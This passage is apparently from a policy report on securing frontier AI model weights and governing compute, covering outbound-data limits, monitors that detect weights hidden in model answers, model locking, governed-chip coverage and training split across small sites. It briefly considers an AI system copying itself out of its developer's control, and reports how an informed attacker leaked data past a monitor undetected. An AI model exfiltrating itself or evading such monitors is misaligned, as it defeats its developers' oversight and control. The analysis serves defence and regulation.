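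On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the security of memory depends partly on the server's main processor, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an Nvidia chip. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control their own memory, which would require design changes. They advise developers to approach chip companies before a new chip's architecture is settled.

In 2025, several academic teams defeated the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors by physically tampering with servers, in some cases using equipment that cost less than $1,000. One team's attack, TEE.fail, obtained keys that processors use for attestation, so a compromised machine could pass as a secure one. The team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

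Despite these results, confidential computing still hinders remote hackers and cloud company administrators who can log in to a server but can't open it. But a developer should not rely on it where an attacker can physically access the machine, and it can't replace guards, locked racks and background checks. A developer that puts its weights in a rented data centre abroad takes a larger risk than one that keeps them in its own building.

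Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware, which may be enough for checking compute reports but is too weak for protecting weights. By the time an inspector finds a broken seal, the thief has a copy that nobody can take back. Preventing theft therefore requires stronger physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

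Progress in AI may also weaken the cryptography that attestation relies on. Faisal reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Eight technology companies urged everyone to switch to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The public does not know which methods the discoveries affect. But someone who learned to forge a chip's signature could use an ordinary computer to impersonate an approved chip and request the key. Petrie's security blocks would be especially hard to repair because, as Ansari explains, each has a circuit for checking one older kind of signature. New governed chips should support the newer methods from the start.

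### Limits on outbound data

Weights are large, and a developer can use this against a thief. If a device at the edge of the data centre limits how fast data can leave, the time needed to steal a model is:

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

One terabyte takes about 12 days to transfer out at one megabyte per second, and about three years at ten kilobytes per second.

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 2.8 terabytes of weights |
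|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 32 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 8.9 years |

The last column is for a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per weight. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could halve these times by storing each weight in half as many bits.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. If each of 10,000 servers could send ten kilobytes per second, together they could send a terabyte in under three hours.

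A regulator could set the limit based on how long a stolen model would stay valuable. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, a theft that takes longer than nine months gives them little that they couldn't have built by then. Making the theft of one terabyte of weights take that long requires a limit of about 42 kilobytes per second. Because text takes up so little space, this is enough for nearly 2,000 people to read a model's answers at normal speed, but far too little for a service with millions of customers.

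A low limit on how fast data can leave a data centre is practical for a cluster that trains models or runs them for a small number of staff. But if customers receive 12.5 trillion tokens of answers a month, at about four bytes each, the data centre has to send out 19 megabytes per second. A limit that allows this rate could also let a terabyte leave in 14 hours. This difference may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

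Thiergart and colleagues propose placing every machine with direct access to the most sensitive weights in an isolated network, which they call a Weight Enclave, and using hardware to limit the data leaving it. They have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company could accept a low limit more easily than a chatbot business. Staff could further reduce the outbound data by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

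The draft standard's main drawback is that it would hinder training across several sites. Data centres that train one model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, and these can be as large as the weights themselves. The standard would require developers to carry large updates between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible and ask for better ideas.

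A hardware limit works even when nobody has noticed the intruder, so it is more dependable than software that looks for suspicious traffic. Anthropic uses both. Its systems can block unusual flows, and in 2025 it expected its limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights before someone noticed would be very hard. Setting limits also forced the company to learn how data moved through its systems.

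Network equipment at the boundary should enforce the limit. None of this requires a governed chip, so a developer can install the equipment without waiting for a new generation of processors.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A data centre that serves the public has to send out a lot of text, and an attacker who controls one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in that text. For example, the attacker could encode them in the wording of answers that look ordinary.

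*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen model weights hidden in a model's answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using a random number. If the developer records the seed, which is the starting point for the random numbers, a second server can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have picked. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and the second server can find the differences.

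Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the second server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. The server also needs to check only a random sample of messages. Suppose a data centre sends out a terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1% of them contain stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 should catch about 1,000 of the bad ones.

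Honest answers don't always match, however, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens in doubt. The attacker can hide data only in those tokens without standing out, so the check reduces the leak but can't stop it completely.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For one of them, they calculated that an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry stolen weights. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, since the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

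The result also depends on generous assumptions. The second server and the logs must be secure, the attacker must not be able to predict which answers will be checked, and data must have no way out except through the chatbot's answers, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can steal a disk.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found a serious problem with using the method day after day. The paper tested an alarm that sounds at the first token the original method classes as dangerous. In tests of a basic attack, the alarm went off for all the honest traffic and none of the stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result shows only that one simple way of using their scores fails.

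Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead added up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor caught every instance of the basic attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms in the tests. A better-informed attacker did better, and on one model went undetected for all 250 answers in the test while leaking about 0.03 bits per token.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. The servers in the example produce 12.5 trillion tokens a month, so even an attacker who controlled all of them would need 21 months. But the key that decrypts the weights may be only 256 bits long, which would take about 8,500 tokens to leak, or a few long answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy from a stolen backup could then decrypt the weights. The key should therefore stay inside hardware that the server's software can't read.

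### Making chips refuse a stolen model

Once a thief has a decrypted copy, the developer's own security can no longer protect it. Some proposals would have governed chips run only approved models. Al Ramiah and colleagues include this idea, which they call model locking, in their plan for pausing AI development, but acknowledge that not all such hardware is ready to use.

A chip could calculate a hash of the weights loaded onto it and block them if the hash was on a list of banned models. This would only stop thieves who run an exact copy, because changing one weight in a trillion changes the hash without noticeably affecting the model's behaviour.

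A chip could check for similar weights instead of identical ones, but weights can change a great deal without changing how the model behaves. The units in each layer of a neural network have no natural order, so someone can rearrange them and adjust the connections to match. The file then looks different, but the model gives the same answers. Rounding the weights or training the model a little more also changes the file. A large model is also split across many chips, so each chip holds only part of it.

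Looser matching would catch more stolen copies, but it would also flag more lawful models. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models for their own use, and each adapted version resembles the original about as closely as a disguised copy resembles the stolen model. If governed chips checked a million lawful models and wrongly matched 0.1%, they would block 1,000 lawful models to find a handful of stolen ones.

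If chips ran only models on an approved list, they wouldn't need to recognise disguised copies of stolen models, because they would block anything not on the list. The FlexHEG proposal includes a version of this in which chips run certain signed models without a licence. But researchers change their models constantly, and weights change at every step of training, so the rules would have to exempt experiments, probably by letting small clusters run anything. One terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so a stolen frontier model could run on a cluster small enough to be exempt.

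Chips that blocked unapproved models would mostly inconvenience lawful users, who would have to register their models. A thief could evade the block by altering the file or using a small cluster. Encryption is more promising because a thief would lack the key needed to use the weights, so the chip would not have to identify stolen models.

### What different thieves could do

Criminal groups are the easiest thieves to hinder. SL3 is meant to keep them out, and the leading developers are close to meeting it. If a group did get the weights, it would probably have to rent chips, and Western cloud companies could check its identity. Chips that blocked banned models might catch a careless group. However, a group that wants a powerful model for fraud or hacking can wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. So although model locking suits criminal groups better than other thieves,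 it would add little to identity checks.

Rules that require two people to approve access matter more against dishonest employees than the outer defences do, because employees are already inside. An American competitor that bought the weights from an employee would have a legal problem, because it would have to hide their source from its own engineers and from the courts. If an employee sold the weights to a foreign government, the problem would be the same as that posed by the government's hackers.

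A state such as China can run a stolen model on chips that American rules don't reach, so licences, model locking and checks on cloud customers won't stop it from using the weights. It could also publish them, and then any criminal group could get them. The theft itself therefore has to be prevented. Because such a state has the resources for physical attacks, bribes and years of preparation, this requires the expensive measures at SL4 and SL5, including isolated networks, low limits on outbound data and chips that protect their own memory.

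An AI system might also try to copy itself out of its developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically for it, but they expect defences against theft by states to help. A hardware limit on outbound data suits this threat particularly well, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the model is misbehaving. An escaped model would still need chips to run on, and if it rented them, it would face the same identity checks as a criminal group.

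### Distillation and stolen ideas

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

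None of the protections for weights prevents distillation. The weights stay encrypted in the data centre, and the server produces the answers it should, so checking them reveals nothing wrong. The amount of data is also small. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies would come to 32 billion tokens if each answer had 2,000. That is about a quarter of 1% of what the developer in the earlier example sends its customers in a month. Chips that blocked stolen models from running wouldn't help either, because the distilled model has new weights.

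Developers can look for suspicious accounts and close them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct distillation attempts may be fairly simple to stop, but that a company that buys other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch. Those conversations come from real customers with ordinary accounts.

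Ideas can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique, unlike a set of weights, isn't contained in a single file that a company can lock away. An engineer may be able to reveal it in a short conversation, and a rival with enough chips could then train a similar model.

These routes weaken but don't eliminate the case for spending heavily to protect the weights of a model that is already on sale. Distillation takes time and chips, and the new model is usually worse than the original. A stolen copy is as capable as the original from the first day, and the thief can remove its safeguards.

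The case for limiting outbound data is strongest for models that a developer has not released. Outsiders can't query such a model, so they can't distil it, and it may be months ahead of anything they can use. It also has few users, so a low limit would hinder the developer relatively little. A government could require that limit on any cluster holding an unreleased frontier model, and inspectors could test it by trying to send out data faster than the limit allows.

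## Chips and training runs that the rules would miss

A limit on the data leaving a data centre works with any chips, but a meter or licence works only on chips that have one. A regulator therefore has to estimate *coverage*, the percentage of compute that comes from governed chips. Coverage depends on when those chips go on sale, how quickly they outnumber older ones, which companies have to build them and where developers install them.

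### How long governed chips would take

CNAS estimated in 2024 that developing secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further estimate from the same authors that it would take another four years after that for enough chips to have them. A programme that started early in 2027 would finish development between mid-2028 and early 2031, and the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

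AI is advancing much faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would be 11 times as big after 18 months and about 7,000 times as big after five and a half years. The second figure is implausible, because the world's total compute would grow only about 150-fold over the same period at recent rates. But even if training compute grew much more slowly, several new generations of models would arrive before governed chips were common. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that pace, 18 months brings as much progress as nearly three years did previously.

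AI might also shorten the wait by speeding up work on security circuits. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is finding out how much its models can help it design its own AI chips. Factories would still have to make the chips, though, and CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck on new compute.

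*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated that, in the best case, a firmware update could bring offline licensing to both new chips and chips already sold within 12 months, and a sturdier hardware version could follow in two to four years. Both versions could use the same licence files, so the regulator could set up its approval process once. Each updated chip could attest that it had the new firmware, and rollback protection would stop the owner from reinstalling the old version. If the government couldn't compel owners to update, it could make their warranties or future chip purchases conditional on updating.

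Firmware has two weaknesses that new hardware could reduce. An owner with the right equipment may be able to defeat the firmware by physically attacking the chip. If a release contains a flaw, an owner who never installs the fix can keep exploiting it. The same paper recommends that outside auditors and researchers test the design, because chip companies want to build it cheaply and avoid disrupting their customers.

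CNAS suggested another way to save time, which is to require the features early and leave them switched off until a government needs them. This is a good answer to the objection that governed chips would come too late, but Congress would have to act years before it is sure it wants to use the features.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Once every new chip is a governed chip, the installed base becomes a smaller part of the total each year, simply because the total is growing. If total compute grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody retires any chips, the installed base's share after *t* years is:

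share = 1 / *g*^*t*

With *g* = 2.5, the share after two years is 1 / 2.5^2, or 16%.

| Growth in total compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 times a year | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 times a year | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

A growth factor of 2.5 is a reasonable guess for now. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure describes new chips, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom, which helps Google and OpenAI build their chips, expects its AI chip revenue to double in each of the next two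 years, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

The assumption that nobody retires old chips is also nearly true. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years. CNAS found in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, so owners have little reason to scrap chips that still earn good money.

At this rate of growth, governed chips would provide 84% of compute after two years, so four years for wide deployment looks cautious. But chip designers wouldn't all switch to governed chips at the same time. If only half the new compute in the first year came from governed chips, their share after two years would be 72%.

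A developer's own coverage could rise faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A company growing that fast would have only 6% of its compute on old chips after two years.

### Why a small share can still be too much

The old chips can still do as much work as before, even as their share of a developer's compute falls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose a developer has that much compute when the requirement takes effect, and its total then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After two years it has the equivalent of 10.6 million H100s, and the old chips make up 16% of the total. If the old chips run at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they can still complete 10^26 FLOP in 41 hours.

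Even if the developer scrapped 99% of these chips, the remaining 17,000 could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. So 84% coverage is far too low for a rule with a fixed FLOP threshold, and even 99% may be too low.

Coverage is more meaningful when a rule applies only to the largest training runs and its threshold rises with them. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's 1.7 million old chips could do that in under nine days. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run two years later would take those chips seven months, and the largest run four years later would take them more than 14 years.

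A policy that slowed the construction of data centres would also slow the replacement of old chips. If total compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the chips already installed would still make up 20% of the total after four years. A government that wants both a slowdown and governed chips should therefore require the governed chips before slowing construction.

### Chips that AI companies design themselves

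A mandate covering only Nvidia would be the easiest to write, but other companies supply about a third of new AI compute. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares what the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100 equivalents: Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The table leaves out Huawei and assumes that total compute grows 2.5-fold each year, that each company's share of new compute stays the same, and that no old chip gets a firmware update.

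| Designers that must comply | Share of new compute | Coverage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 68% | 57% |
| Nvidia and Google | 90% | 75% |
| Nvidia, Google and Amazon | 95% | 80% |
| Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | 100% | 84% |

If firmware updates turned half of the old compute into governed compute, coverage under the Nvidia mandate would rise from 57% to 65%.

Companies differ widely in how much they rely on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs. A mandate on Nvidia chips would therefore hardly affect Google. Meta and Microsoft would carry most of the burden because they rely mostly on Nvidia.

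Other developers are moving away from Nvidia too. CRN reports that Broadcom plans to deliver one gigawatt of Google's TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and five more in 2027. OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeno, is already shipping, and Broadcom expects OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. Broadcom promotes Jalapeno for inference, but training rules would still have to cover it, because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference. *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was building a team to design chips.

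A mandate covering every chip designer would solve this problem, but Google and others would then build the meters used to check their own compliance. Few outsiders would know a chip well enough to notice if its meter under-counted.

The best protection would be a common metering circuit that an independent body designs and every company has to include. Caliptra, an open specification for a chip's root of trust, is a starting point. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes it as a project of an industry group that includes almost every large chip and computing company. The regulator, not the developer, would hold the key that approves the circuit's firmware. Laboratories would still have to check finished chips, because a designer could connect an accurate meter to the wrong part of the chip.

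The suppliers could provide a second source of evidence. Epoch AI identifies Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner on TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip as supporting Amazon's Trainium. Their engineers know these designs well enough to give useful testimony. But the suppliers aren't neutral. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest customer for custom AI chips in 2027, so it has a lot to lose by upsetting Anthropic.

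A developer that trains on a competitor's chips is easier to check. Google has no obvious reason to help Anthropic under-report its compute, so a TPU's meter is more credible when Anthropic uses the chip than when Google does. Anthropic would lose that advantage if it switched to its own chips.

Developers may also start to own their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so cloud companies now keep separate records of it. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects both to run their own data centres in the long term. If a developer designed the chips, owned the site and kept the logs, the regulator would lose most of its independent evidence about compute. Sensors on the power cables would then be more valuable, because they work without the chip designer's help.

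### Data centres abroad

A developer could also put its new chips in another country without moving any existing ones. If its compute grew 2.5-fold each year and it installed every new chip abroad, 84% of its compute would be abroad after two years.

A developer that wanted to avoid the rules by building abroad would find it hard to get a site for its chips. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost around $35 billion. Few places can supply that much electricity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everywhere else. A requirement to meter chips would cost far too little to justify building abroad, but a tight cap on compute might justify it.

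An American company remains subject to American law when it moves its chips abroad. Congress can regulate what the company does in other countries, though courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The statute should therefore place the duty on the developer and cover any model that the company or its subsidiaries train, wherever the chips are. A regulator could then demand records from the head office, fine the company, or stop it from selling the model to American customers. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, because it applies to models sold in Europe regardless of where the developer trained them.

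The regulator could not send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host government's permission, and local law might forbid the company to hand over some records. Governed chips would therefore add more to ordinary enforcement abroad than at home, since the regulator could get signed readings from another country more easily than it could send inspectors there.

American officials can also set conditions on exported chips, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version of these checks might cost less than $1 million to set up. This version could confirm that a chip was still in the country where the developer had declared it.

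These powers are weakest against a company that moves its headquarters, staff and ownership abroad. The United States could still block chip sales to it or bar its models from the American market. A developer with American investors and customers would therefore stand to lose a lot by moving abroad to avoid a meter.

CNAS points out that only a few countries, notably Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, hold important positions in making the most advanced chips. If these allies agreed on a standard, new chips would carry the mechanism wherever developers installed them. Allies that host data centres could also inspect them on each other's behalf and adopt the same thresholds. The main difficulty would be a country that wanted data-centre investment and had no rules of its own for frontier developers.

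### Training across many small sites

Inspectors find large data centres easily, so a developer might try to train a model on many small groups of chips instead. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Rahman (2026) estimated how well this would work.

Ordinary training needs very fast links because the chips exchange results at every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, which greatly reduces the data they exchange. Rahman built a simulator of such training from published experiments, assuming ordinary internet connections and at most the equivalent of 16 H100s at each site. That is the registration limit in a proposed international agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. Training could last up to 740 days.

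The simulator applies two penalties:

useful compute = FLOP performed × efficiency × model-size factor

Efficiency falls because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining many of them works poorly. The model-size factor accounts for a separate loss of efficiency, which occurs because a small site's limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. Useful compute is the amount needed to train an equally good model in one ordinary data centre.

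| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The targets already allow for the first penalty but not the second. To reach the 10^26 target, the chips would have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 12 times the useful compute. The third target is ten times the compute of the second but costs more than 120 times as much.

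Rahman concludes that a developer could evade every existing or proposed compute threshold in this way. This is well supported for the lower thresholds but less so for the highest. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. Most of the simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman acknowledges that the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the developer has all the fresh data it needs.

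A domestic regulator should be especially doubtful about the 740 days. If training takes too long, a competitor that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will finish with a better model. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest useful run = 1 / (*h* + *s* + *i*)

Here *h*, *s* and *i* are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. These three quantities currently grow by factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, so the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. The result is 0.375 years, or four and a half months. The limit of 740 days applies only if an international agreement has slowed progress dramatically.

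Ordinary domestic rules wouldn't do that. To finish in four and a half months, the developer would need at least 5.4 times as much hardware, which would raise the cost of the largest run from $3.8 billion to more than $20 billion. Rahman argues that a shorter deadline would make illicit models worse but not infeasible. That is plausible at 10^25 FLOP, where the hardware would still cost less than $200 million if efficiency did not fall.

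### Would a large company do this?

A large, visible developer would gain little from scattering its chips. The 10^26 FLOP run in Rahman's table uses about 75,000 H100s, roughly 4% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In an ordinary data centre, the same chips could finish the run in 38 days instead of two years and produce a much better model. A large company that wanted to hide a run would do better to disguise it among its normal work, a problem that meters and audits address.

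It would also be hard to keep thousands of sites secret, because the company would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, rent the buildings and employ people to install and repair the equipment. Rahman expects purchases on that scale by a private company to be easy to detect. Power data and satellite images would probably not reveal the sites, since each would use only about as much electricity as 18 American homes, and encrypted internet traffic would reveal little. The resulting training run would be too small to justify the risk. Its useful compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about what Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took, and less than a twentieth of what Grok 4 took.

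Scattering chips across small sites suits a company that nobody is watching and that needs only about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold AB 1 would set. But under current US law, such a company wouldn't need to do this. No federal rule requires anyone to report a cluster, and the revoked executive order covered only the very largest ones. Small sites would become attractive only after a government started to register much smaller clusters.

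Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and against states. A chip registry with location checks and a whistleblower reward programme both score high against companies and impose little burden on anyone else. Training scattered across sites would need many more workers than training in one data centre, so more people could report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for the rewards, since it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Short-notice inspections score medium, and monitoring internet traffic scores very low.

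Rahman also recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require around five times as many sites to reach the same quality. It would exempt typical research workstations and single servers. A domestic regulator doesn't need a limit that low to supervise OpenAI or Google, but might want one if it extended its rules to companies near AB 1's threshold.

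### Finding and retiring older chips

The most dependable remedies for incomplete coverage are mostly administrative.

| Remedy | Earliest start | What it would achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | When a law takes effect | Shows who owns each chip and where it is | Doesn't show how the owner uses the chip |
| Declarations of older stock | When a law takes effect | Brings the installed base into the registry | Depends on owners' honesty |
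| Inspections | When a law takes effect | Test the registry and the declarations | Inspectors have to know where to look |
| Firmware updates | About a year, in the best case | Turn some older chips into governed chips | Physical attacks |
| Retirement rules | A few years after governed chips go on sale | Remove the remaining ungoverned chips | Owners may sell them to someone else |

In a registry, every owner would report when it bought, moved, sold or scrapped a chip. The regulator could cover most of the market quickly, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It could compare their reports with Nvidia's sales. Those sales wouldn't include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the regulator would need production figures from the companies' partners and the factories that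 make them.

The registry would have to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of a fleet of 1.7 million chips, the missing 17,000 would be enough for the 17-day run described above. An error of that size might come from ordinary mistakes, such as a pallet of spares that nobody recorded, so the regulator would have to investigate many gaps that turned out to be innocent. A registry would still be the best first step, because it needs no new hardware and would help auditors even if Congress never required governed chips.

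For older chips, the law could set a deadline for owners to list the identity number of every AI chip they hold. Chips like the H100 could then send a signed response to a monthly check, to show that they still exist and that the owner hasn't sold them. A chip that failed to respond might be broken, in storage or in someone else's data centre, and an inspector could find out which. Inspectors would need to make occasional visits to check chips too old for attestation.

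A developer might also supplement a run on governed chips with undeclared old chips. The meters might record 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below SB 53's threshold, while old chips elsewhere added another 2 × 10^25, bringing the total above it. Rahman warns that newer training methods make such mixed runs practical. A regulator would be more likely to detect them if it required all ungoverned chips to stay in declared clusters that only served customers and had sensors to detect training.

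Requiring developers to retire their old chips would eventually close the gap, and they would lose a much smaller share of their compute if the requirement took effect later. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and it has to give up its old chips after two years, it loses 16% of its compute, which would take about ten weeks of growth to replace. After four years, it would lose less than 3%, or about ten days of growth. The law would also have to control where the chips went. If the developer could sell them to anyone, ungoverned compute would move from a company that inspectors visit to buyers they may not know about. Owners should therefore have to destroy retired chips or transfer them to another registered owner.
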